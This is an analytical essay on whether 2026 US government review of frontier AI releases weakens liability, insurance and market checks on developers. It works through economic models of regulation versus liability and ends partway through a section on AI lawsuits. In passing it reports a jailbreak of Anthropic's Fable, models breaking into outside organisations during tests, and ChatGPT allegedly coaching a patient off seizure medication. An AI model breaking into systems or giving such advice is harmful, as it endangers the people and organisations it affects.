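# Whether government pre-approval of frontier AI releases weakens market and liability checks

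## Government review of frontier AI releases and the other checks on developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before 2026, American companies decided for themselves when to release these models. Government testers might examine a model first if the company let them, and after release the company answered to courts, customers and investors. In 2026 the federal government began deciding, one model at a time, when companies could release some frontier models, and in June it forced one off the market for nearly three weeks.

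Whether government review makes AI safer depends partly on the quality of the review and partly on how it affects the existing checks on developers. It might weaken them, because a developer with official permission may find lawsuits easier to win, and its customers may stop asking questions that they assume an official has asked. It might also strengthen them by producing information that courts, insurers and buyers would otherwise lack. Economists would call government approval a substitute for the existing checks if it makes them weaker or less useful, and a complement if it makes them stronger or more useful.

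### What counts as pre-approval

Pre-approval is a rule or practice under which a developer may not release a particular model until a government body agrees. The definition includes practice because Congress has passed no law creating such a system for AI, and much of the argument in 2026 was over whether one existed in practice.

Licensing, auditing and disclosure rules are easy to confuse with government pre-approval of AI releases. A government that licenses firms decides which ones may operate, and a licensed firm can then release new products without asking each time. An auditor checks whether a company follows the rules, or its own stated procedures, and reports the findings, but the company still chooses when to release. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report certain facts and leaves it to others to act on them. One bill can contain several of these. According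 to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combines transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing. When American commentators write of "de facto licensing" for AI, they nearly always mean the approval of individual models.

A company that is licensed, audited or required to disclose information still decides for itself whether to release a given model. Under pre-approval, the government shares in that decision. If the model then harms someone, the company can argue that officials reviewed it and allowed its release, an argument that a company that was only audited or licensed cannot make as forcefully.

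### Lawsuits, insurers, customers and investors

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. People usually enforce it by suing after the harm, but it affects safety earlier because companies anticipate having to pay. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million in expected damages, a company that would have to pay those damages saves money by installing it. This incentive works only if victims can trace the harm to the developer, a court is willing to hold the developer responsible, and the developer has enough money to pay.

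Insurers take on some of a company's liability in return for a premium. Because they then bear part of the cost of the company's carelessness, they have a reason to charge risky clients more, inspect them, require precautions and turn some of them away. This helps preserve the deterrent effect of liability, which insurance could otherwise weaken by sparing careless companies some of that cost.

Customers can test a model before they rely on it, bargain over contract terms or buy from a competitor. The important customers for frontier models are often organisations. De Mooy mentions universities, health systems and banks among those that now build on these models. They have more at stake than someone who chats with a model at home, and more ways to check it.

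Investors may push a developer towards caution or speed, since they lose money when an accident, a lawsuit or a government order hits the company but gain when it moves quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model to improve safeguards. The shares were up more than 10 per cent that day, after falling the week before, according to The Business Times in *‘Beyond our control’*. This was one day's trading on several pieces of news, so it doesn't show that investors reward caution and suggests at most that the delay did not frighten them.

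Market discipline is the pressure to be careful that customers, investors and insurers put on developers by being able to leave or charge more. Lawsuits are a separate check because they are backed by law, although fear of them is a large part of why insurers and investors apply that pressure.

### How Washington came to review releases

Government testing of unreleased models began as a voluntary arrangement. The James Madison Institute, which opposes mandatory review, notes that in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements. None of these agreements gave CAISI the power to block a release.

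The change followed Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the preview version found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through an early-access programme, Project Glasswing. The White House refused when the company wanted to widen access.

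Officials then disagreed in public about what should come next. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order that would require developers to prove advanced models safe before release, and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later stressed that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory and that a later one included a request for 90 days of access. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the White House pulled a version of the order in May, when technology executives had already assembled for the ceremony.

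On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the model's release to those partners, which would normally come before public release, although many accounts count the 30 days back from public release. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority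 for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, the successor to the spring's preview, and Fable 5, its publicly available version. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for all customers, and they stayed offline for nineteen days, until 1 July. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, attributes the order to a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, which officials believed could open Fable's cyber capabilities to people without approval. The administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

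An official told Axios, in remarks that Transformer quotes, that Anthropic's model Fable had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is an unusual reason to withhold a product, since the FDA, for example, holds back a drug because of something about the drug itself. By the official's account, Fable's return depended on the government's defences, so permission to sell it again would be little evidence of whether Anthropic had made it safer.

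On 26 June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI opened a limited preview to a small group of partners and said publicly that it had told the government about their participation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

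The agencies finished their framework in early August, and the White House kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covers or who has access to it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large developers had seen the document while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish it.

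In the autumn the administration shifted its public emphasis towards self-policing. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary promise to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as a move in the opposite direction from June's order. On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. On 3 December officials and signatories met and set two deadlines: an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and a first compliance review by each company's board committee by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration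 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord did not withdraw the June order. Meanwhile, CAISI (since renamed), the office with the longest experience of testing models, was weak. It had an annual budget of $10 million, no permanent director and no recent publications, and the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

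Members of Congress and, less predictably, developers pressed for a government power with a proper legal basis. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and a House Democrat began to rework the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier-model safety. In a single roadmap, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for both government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models and AI liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, after which a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to the summary in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

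### Is this licensing?

The order's wording is the best evidence that it does not require government approval before release. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) disclaims any permit requirement. A president also could not have created such a requirement without statutory authority. Just Security notes that the order invokes no existing statute and predicts that courts would quickly stop a permitting scheme that lacked one.

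Those who still see licensing point to the government's conduct. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the sequence does. OpenAI received a "request" two weeks after officials had shut down a competitor's product, and it knew what might follow a refusal. The two organisations' agreement is more telling because they sit on different sides of American politics. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, had already warned that participation might be close to mandatory, because a developer that stayed out would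 risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

Just Security's prediction about the courts may be legally correct. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that export-control rules are a strained basis for the Fable order. One problem is that those rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner, and the Commerce Department's own export bureau has taken the position that potential access alone is not release. Another is that the control category that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, came from a Biden-era rule that the same bureau rescinded in May 2025. But a judgment that arrives months later is of limited use to a company that loses its flagship product for nineteen days. De Mooy supposes that the laboratories reasoned roughly this way and decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

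By the definition above, the United States practiced pre-approval for at least two releases in the summer of 2026, but no rule required it. The country also lacked most of the safeguards that usually accompany such a rule. De Mooy accepts review before release in principle, but asks for published thresholds, a time limit after which the developer may release by default, written reasons and an appeal. None of these was public by December. Transformer, also sympathetic to oversight, judged the Fable order the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and was imposed after customers had come to depend on the product.

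### The case against approval, and the reply

Daniel Castro made the opposing case in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, while the White House was still considering its order. He rejects Hassett's comparison with medicines, arguing that a model is an information product, closer to software, publishing or speech than to a physical drug that enters human bodies. American law has long let publishers publish without permission and held them liable afterwards for defamation, fraud or incitement. Even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has produced years of disputes over delay.

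Castro also contrasts developers' cycles of months with the five to nine years the Federal Aviation Administration takes to review the safety of a new aircraft. He argues that requiring permission for releases would make technical decisions political and lead companies to compete more on their standing with officials than on the merit of their products. He asks readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the Pentagon) if the government could have held up every commercial release the company made. He adds that foreign developers would carry on, and anyone could download their open models. He would prefer that Congress give CAISI more money for voluntary testing and that everyone fix their insecure software.

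The two known interventions lasted 19 and 12 days, far less time than it takes to certify an aircraft, although no published limit prevents a longer one. The worry about politics looks stronger than when Castro wrote. When the government shut down Fable, it was also fighting Anthropic in court over its designation of the company as a "supply chain risk", and Transformer found it hard to tell whether concern for safety or dislike of the company lay behind the order. The publication analogy fits poorly with Mythos, the case that started the debate. Officials were alarmed that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities itself, whereas a book about burglary can only describe how to break in. Even if courts did treat models as speech, requiring approval could still be lawful. American law allows some licensing of expression if there are clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge,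 safeguards that the practice of 2026 broadly lacked.

Supporters of approval reply that damages cannot repair some harms, such as deaths. The risks that the Center for American Progress lists, including help with biological or chemical attacks and loss of control over a system, could cause losses greater than any developer could pay, which would make liability a weak deterrent. Transformer concludes from this that private companies should not decide alone which risks society bears. OpenAI took a similar position in June, when it asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI. The Decoder, in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, suggests that OpenAI's motives may be mixed, since compulsory review would favour large, well-funded companies over their cheaper Chinese competitors.

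The reply works where harm is vast and irreversible. It doesn't justify requiring permission for a model whose failures would cause costly damage that the developer could pay for. It also supports stopping models when they become dangerous, which may not be at release. According to KTVU's list of incidents, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. A regulator that could only block releases could not have prevented these break-ins. Amodei's proposal therefore asks for risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as well as before release.

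### The crowding-out claim

Castro's complaints about delay and politics concern the drawbacks of approval itself. The crowding-out claim is narrower and doesn't depend on them. Crowding out happens when introducing one check weakens another. Even a quick, impartial review could have this effect, and delay or political influence wouldn't necessarily produce it.

Government approval can reduce accidents even if it weakens the other checks, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that lawsuits and market discipline together prevent 40 of every 100 serious accidents, and that a government review would by itself prevent 50. If the two work independently, 30 accidents remain. If the review halves the strength of the older checks, 40 remain, which is still far fewer than the 60 that would happen without a review. But if a weak review would by itself prevent only 10 in 100 and also halves the older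 checks, 72 accidents remain, more than with no review. The danger is therefore greatest when approval reassures people even though the review tests little.

Crowding out can happen in three ways. Legal displacement, in which approval removes or weakens the right to sue, is the most visible because it appears in legal texts. Congress can pass a law that displaces state law, including claims for damages under it, which lawyers call preemption. A statute or a court can also give developers a compliance defence, so that meeting the regulator's requirements wholly or partly answers a claim. Executive Order 14409 does neither, and it does not mention liability or insurance. Section 5(c) says the order creates no rights enforceable against the United States "or any other person", but that does not affect existing claims against developers. Clayton, the head of the task force, said in a television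 interview in October that developers are responsible for AI products that hack websites. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His remarks do not bind courts, but they show that he did not regard government review as a reason to excuse developers.

Government review may also make other people less vigilant, even if no law changes. A hospital that would have tested a model for itself may take its release as a sign that someone competent already has, and an insurer or a shareholder may reason the same way. De Mooy suggests that the government could encourage developers to take part by letting them advertise that their models had completed the review, and such advertising could have this effect. Buyers might assume that the review covers more than it does. The benchmark in the order measures cyber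 capability, not whether a model gives sound medical advice, and buyers cannot look up the result because the process is classified. The Fable shutdown may have made customers more vigilant, since they learned without warning that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier. But it gave them a reason to keep a second supplier, which does not require checking the first one's safety.

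Finally, the developer may itself make less effort. A company that knows what the examiner tests can do only enough to pass, or move people from safety research to satisfying officials. American developers could hardly have aimed for a bare pass in 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Developers could still spend money on relations with the White House, as Castro feared. They continued to restrain themselves while the review was in place. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns, and Anthropic postponed its training run in November. But both decisions followed a summer of hacking incidents and growing public alarm, so it is hard to tell from them how the review alone affected either company's caution.

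## How a safety standard and the threat of lawsuits affect precaution

The amount of care that government approval could crowd out depends on how much the threat of lawsuits was already producing. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly with factories, drugs and toxic waste in mind, by comparing liability with safety regulation. Under safety regulation, a regulator sets a minimum level of care and bars any firm that falls short from the activity. Pre-approval is roughly this kind of regulation.

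### Who knows the risk, and who would pay

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. One is whether the private party or the regulator knows more about the risk. A man who cuts down a tree in his back garden can see whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, and no agency could know as much about every tree. Liability leaves the decision with him. Agencies may know more when a risk takes medical or ecological expertise to assess. Frontier AI seems to be a mixed case, because the developer knows how it trained the model and the results of its own tests, while an intelligence agency may know more about the attackers who would misuse the model.

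The threat of lawsuits also deters a firm less if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. If a firm with assets of $40 million might cause $100 million of harm, bankruptcy limits its loss to $40 million, and it has no financial reason to guard against the rest. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Even a large firm can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough. Shavell gives the examples of nuclear accidents and drugs with harmful side effects.

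A firm may also never be sued. Victims may be unable to tell whether a lung cancer came from the workplace, from X-rays or from natural causes. The illness may appear decades later, or the harm may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Even when victims sue and the firm can pay, damages can fall short because money compensates only partly for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that this shortfall, too, can justify adding a safety standard to negligence liability, at least where potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk.

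Finally, liability costs less to administer than regulation. A regulator has to check firms whether or not they ever hurt anyone, whereas a court examines a firm's conduct only after an accident. Shavell (2012) models this advantage separately in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. (A negligence rule makes a firm pay for harm only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, while strict liability makes it pay regardless.) The saving matters most when accidents are rare and there are many firms. It matters less for frontier AI, where a handful of developers release a few models a year.

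### Why Shavell favoured using both

Shavell modeled the argument mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which became the journal article *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). Each firm spends an amount x on care, and p(x) is the chance that it causes an accident. More care lowers this chance, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h, which varies across firms. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h is distributed across firms.

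The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that someone sues, h is the harm the firm might cause, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The firm takes too little care if q is below 1 or h exceeds y. It still takes more care as h rises, until h reaches y. Beyond that point, a larger h doesn't change how much the firm spends on care.

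A regulator that can't tell how dangerous each firm is has to set one standard for all of them. The best it can do is require the care that would suit a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on precaution and more dangerous firms spend too little.

When a safety standard and the threat of lawsuits both apply, each firm spends either what the standard requires or what the threat of lawsuits would make it spend, whichever is greater. The standard makes the least careful firms spend more on precaution, and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms spend more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without lawsuits, so the safest firms waste less money on precaution they don't need.

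In Shavell's numerical example, the best mix of regulation and liability depends on how strong liability is. Firms would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator acting alone would make each spend $86.12 on care. If every firm has assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, liability alone does better than that standard. Using both does better still, with the standard cut to $70, which raises spending only at firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If firms have assets of $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance of being sued, liability adds nothing to the standard, because the threat of a lawsuit never makes any firm spend more than $86.12. If every firm is certain to be sued and can pay in full, the standard adds nothing to liability.

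Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the danger that the firms don't. A standard is most valuable when firms underestimate the danger, and may be useless when they overestimate it. He assumed that the regulator can't share the knowledge with firms because it is too technical or complex. An AI regulator sometimes could share it, and officials who explain a security flaw to a developer's engineers may get much of the benefit of a standard without setting one.

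Shavell's regulator sets a uniform standard because it cannot see each firm's circumstances, but an official who approves AI models case by case can, in principle, see them. If officials learned from the review how much harm each model could do and which precautions would prevent it, they could require the right care from each developer, and lawsuits would be unnecessary as a deterrent. The less officials learn, the more useful liability becomes.

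Shavell claimed that American law at the time roughly matched the theory. He pointed out that meeting regulatory requirements did not generally make a firm immune from lawsuits, and that people seemed to regard those requirements as a minimum. But he acknowledged that interest groups also shape the rules. The match is weak evidence that the law was right, since courts and legislatures could have reached the same arrangement for other reasons.

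### A worked example for an AI release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause one kind of disaster. The figures here are invented, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars. If the developer spends x on care, the chance of disaster is 0.01/(1 + x), which is 1 in 100 if it spends nothing and 1 in 1,000 if it spends 9. A disaster would cause 100,000 ($100 billion) of harm. The developer has assets of 40,000, and there is a 50% chance that a court would hold it liable for a disaster.

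Expected harm is the chance of disaster multiplied by the harm, or 1,000/(1 + x). Society does best when the sum of spending on care and expected harm, x + 1,000/(1 + x), is as small as possible. This happens when (1 + x)² = 1,000, so the best spending on care is about 30.6.

The developer would lose at most 40,000 in a disaster, and only in half of disasters, so a disaster costs it 20,000 on average and its expected damages are 200/(1 + x). It minimises x + 200/(1 + x) by spending about 13.1 on care, less than half of what would be best. A negligence rule that required care of 30.6 would not change this. Spending 30.6 would protect the developer from lawsuits, but it would still spend 13.1, because it expects care and damages together to cost only about 27.3 at that level.

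Now suppose the government will approve the release only if the developer spends at least 8 on precaution. If the developer remains liable, the standard changes nothing, because fear of lawsuits already makes it spend 13.1. If approval also makes it immune, it has no financial reason to spend more than 8, so it cuts its spending to that level. Expected harm then rises from about 71, the level with no review, to 111.

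The table compares these outcomes with some alternatives.

| Arrangement | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard and no liability | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard of 8, developer immune | 8 | 1 in 900 | 111 | 119 |
| Liability, with or without a standard of 8 | 13.1 | 1 in 1,414 | 71 | 84 |
| Standard of 20, developer immune or liable | 20 | 1 in 2,100 | 48 | 68 |
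| Liability with full insurance, priced to care | 21.4 | 1 in 2,236 | 45 | 66 |
| Best for society | 30.6 | 1 in 3,162 | 32 | 62 |

Immunity does not reduce precaution when the standard is 20. A developer that would otherwise have spent 13.1 has to spend 20 to get approval, and liability would not make it spend more. Immunity reduces precaution only when the standard is lower than the level of care that liability would have produced.

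A partial defence also weakens precaution, though less than full immunity does. Suppose that meeting the standard of 8 only creates a presumption that the developer was careful, which cuts the chance of liability from one half to one quarter. The developer then spends 9, barely above the standard, and expected harm is 100.

Courts could make up for the chance that a firm escapes suit by increasing the damages for firms that are sued. In this example the chance of escape is even, so courts could double the damages. Doubling would achieve nothing here, because the developer cannot pay even the original 100,000.

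Insurance would help, but only if the insurer could see how careful the developer was. Suppose it could, and that it covered the full 100,000 and charged a premium equal to the damages it expected to pay. The premium would be 500/(1 + x), and the developer would spend 21.4 on care to keep it down.

Insurance also affects whether immunity increases harm. With a standard of 20, immunity did not increase expected harm while the developer was poorly insured. With full insurance, liability would produce care of 21.4, so immunity raises expected harm from about 45 to 48. The increase is small here, but a legislature that grants immunity because lawsuits are weak today also gives up the extra care they would produce if insurance improved.

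### When firms cannot predict the courts

In the example, the developer knows its chance of being held liable, and taking more care does not change it. Under negligence law, firms often have to guess how much care a court will later consider adequate. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) showed that this uncertainty can make a safety standard and negligence liability complements, even if every firm can pay damages and every victim sues.

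Kolstad and colleagues' 1987 working paper explains how uncertainty about the legal standard affects the care a firm takes. Extra care reduces a firm's expected damages by making accidents less likely or less severe, and by making a court less likely to find the firm negligent. A firm that is fairly sure what the court will require can gain a good deal of protection by going slightly beyond it, so it tends to take too much care. A firm with little idea what the court will require gains little protection from each extra dollar it spends on care, so it tends to take too little. The paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology with this much uncertainty. Frontier AI is similarly unfamiliar, so too little care is the more likely error.

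A minimum standard reduces a firm's uncertainty about what a court will require by ruling out the lowest possibilities. Suppose a firm thinks a court is equally likely to require spending of 5, 15 or 25. If it spends 10, it expects a court to find it negligent two times out of three. If a regulator then sets a minimum of 8, and the firm concludes that no court would accept less, the firm rules out 5 and expects to lose every time if it spends 10. It now has a stronger reason to spend 15 or more, although the regulator requires only 8. This added pressure does harm if firms were already taking too much care. When it helps, the best minimum is generally below the level of care that is best for society, because the fear of lawsuits raises care the rest of the way.

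This result depends on Kolstad and colleagues' assumption that firms see the regulator's minimum as the least a court might require. They note that no court at the time accepted compliance as a complete defence, and acknowledge that their results depend on how the standard changes a firm's beliefs. If judges or juries instead took approval as proof of adequate care, the firm would stop worrying that a court might require 15 or 25 and would have no reason to spend more than 8. The same review could therefore strengthen or weaken lawsuits, depending on how courts treat it as evidence.

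Patrick Schmitz, then an economist at the University of Bonn, pointed out in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000) that Kolstad and colleagues' regulator could simply require the best level of care, so their analysis doesn't explain why anyone should keep liability. He also mentions technical difficulties in their analysis, discussed in Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998). His objection about liability applies to the worked example too, because a government that knew the right figure was 30.6 could require it and leave the courts out. The case for keeping liability therefore depends on reasons to think the government won't know that figure or won't insist on it.

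### Rich and poor developers

Schmitz also challenged Shavell's result. In Shavell's model, all firms have the same assets, and courts award damages equal to the harm even though some firms escape suit. Schmitz shows that if courts raise damages to allow for those escapes, combining a safety standard with liability is never better than using the right one alone. Under liability alone, firms take the right care if their possible harm is small enough for the threat of damages to cover. More dangerous firms take too little care, and they all take the same amount because their assets are the same. A standard below that level only makes safe firms spend too much on precaution, and a standard above it determines what every firm does, so liability has no further effect.

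However, Schmitz proves that using both a safety standard and liability can be better than using either alone when firms differ in wealth. Poor firms need a standard because they have little to lose from a lawsuit, while rich firms respond to lawsuits and will often take more precaution than the standard requires. Schmitz also proves that the standard should again be lower than it would be without liability.

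If the worked example includes a second developer with the same dangerous model but assets of only 4,000, liability alone makes that developer spend about 3.5 on precaution. Its expected harm is then 224, compared with 71 for the larger developer, for a total of about 294. With a standard of 8 and immunity for both, the small developer takes more care and the large one less, and the total is 222. With the standard and liability together, the total falls to 182, because the small developer raises its spending to 8 and the large one still spends 13.1.

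Schmitz adds that if the regulator could set different standards for rich and poor firms, as it might under case-by-case approval, it would again have no reason to apply both checks to the same firm, because poor firms would face the standard and rich ones only liability. He doubts that this would be acceptable, since the law is supposed to treat firms equally. In 2026 the American government did almost the opposite when it intervened in the releases of two of the best-funded developers. In Schmitz's terms, that makes sense only if officials feared harm that even those companies could not pay for, or doubted that anyone would successfully sue them.

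### The argument for immunity

Liability can make firms more careful, but it can also stop them from doing useful things. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) point out that courts make mistakes. The risk of unpredictable litigation may keep firms from entering a market or developing a product even when society would gain from it. They argue that if a regulator can find out in advance how risky firms are and set standards accordingly, compliance should sometimes bar lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

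In the worked example, the choice of rule can determine whether the developer releases its model, even if courts make no costly mistakes. Suppose the developer expects the model to earn 20 before paying for care or damages. Under liability it expects those to cost 27.3, so it abandons the project. With a standard of 8 and immunity, it pays only 8 and goes ahead. The public then bears expected harm of 111, and the release is worthwhile only if the model's total value to everyone, including the developer, is more than 119. A medical model might easily be worth that much, though a slightly better chatbot might not.

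Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument is therefore a serious reason not to assume that more liability is always better. But it supports immunity only where approval is based on real information about the risk. If the regulator learns little from its review, it has no basis for choosing the standard, and immunity would encourage harmful releases along with useful ones.

A simpler objection is that a firm which has satisfied the regulator shouldn't have to pay damages as well. Kyle Logue, a law professor, asks in *Coordinating Sanctions in Tort* how liability should adjust when an agency already regulates or taxes the same activity. The objection is justified for a tax, because a firm that pays a tax equal to its expected harm and then pays damages for the same harm has paid for it twice. An approval standard collects no such payment. In the worked example, the developer that spends 8 to win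 approval has paid nothing towards the remaining expected harm of 111.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes officials can measure care exactly and enforce the standard perfectly. In practice they may require too much or too little. If they required 60, nearly twice the best amount, care plus expected harm would total 76, still less than the 84 under liability alone. Too low a standard combined with immunity costs far more. But these comparisons depend on the enormous harm in the example. For a model whose worst failure would cost 1,000 rather than 100,000, the best amount to spend on care is only about 2.2, so nearly all of a required 60 would be wasted. The calculation also leaves out the benefits users lose while they wait for approval.

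A developer can also take several kinds of precaution, such as protecting a model against hackers, testing whether it helps people make weapons, and watching for misuse after release. Money spent on one may do nothing for the others. Suppose the model could cause two separate disasters, each with the figures above and its own precautions. Officials test for the first and require spending of 20 on it, but approval gives immunity for both. The developer then has no legal reason to spend anything on the second, and if it spends nothing, expected harm from that disaster rises from 71 to 1,000. A real developer would still spend something, to protect its reputation or because its staff care about safety. Limiting immunity to the risk that officials tested would avoid the problem, because the developer would still be liable for the second disaster and would spend 13.1 on preventing it.

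Risks change after approval as well. Suppose that a month after the model's release, someone discovers a way to misuse it that doubles the chance of disaster at every level of care, and the developer can still add safeguards. If the developer is liable, it raises its spending from 13.1 to 19, and expected harm is 100. If it is immune, its spending stays at 8 and expected harm is 222, unless officials notice the change and revise the standard. Liability gives the developer a reason to act on what it learns without waiting for officials.

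Some harms would be too large for any developer or insurer to pay for. If the disaster would cost 10 million in these units, or $10 trillion, society would want the developer to spend about 315 on care. A liable developer with assets of 40,000 would still spend only 13.1, because it could lose no more than before. A standard of 20 would cut expected harm from about 7,100 to 4,800, and adding immunity from lawsuits would not change that. Liability would increase care only if the standard were below 13.1, which would be far too low for harm on this scale with or without liability.

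## How far liability and insurance restrain AI developers today

The developer in the worked example had a 50% chance of escaping liability for a disaster and $40 billion to lose. Nobody knows what that chance is for a real developer, because American courts have only begun to rule on harm from AI models. The amount a developer could lose is easier to estimate, at least for the richest companies. If lawsuits and insurance restrain developers very little today, government approval can't weaken that restraint much.

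### What a plaintiff has to prove

A person who sues a developer for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took too little care, and that this caused harm for which a court can award damages. In a product-liability claim, the plaintiff must show that the company sold a defective product, but may not have to show that it was careless. Lawyers often plead both. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of Raine, a suit over the death of a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. The plaintiffs argue that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

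When a user harms someone else, plaintiffs often struggle to show that the developer had a duty to prevent it, since American law doesn't generally require one person to prevent another's crime. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the killer's first account for conversations about armed violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits say that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI replies that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also rejects a comparison with psychotherapists,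 who may have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats.

In the suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The courts' rulings on duty will also matter when someone uses a model to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, because those are also crimes by a third party. Officials justify reviewing models largely by the danger of such misuse.

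A product-liability claim can fail before anyone examines the defect if the court decides that a chatbot is not a product. OpenAI told the Tumbler Ridge court that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a tangible, static product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported that the company made the same objection in Florida. If a court agrees, the plaintiffs have to prove carelessness instead.

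If the court disagrees, the plaintiffs still have to identify a defect, often by showing that a safer design was available. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine. They base part of their case on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the rulebook's ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed.

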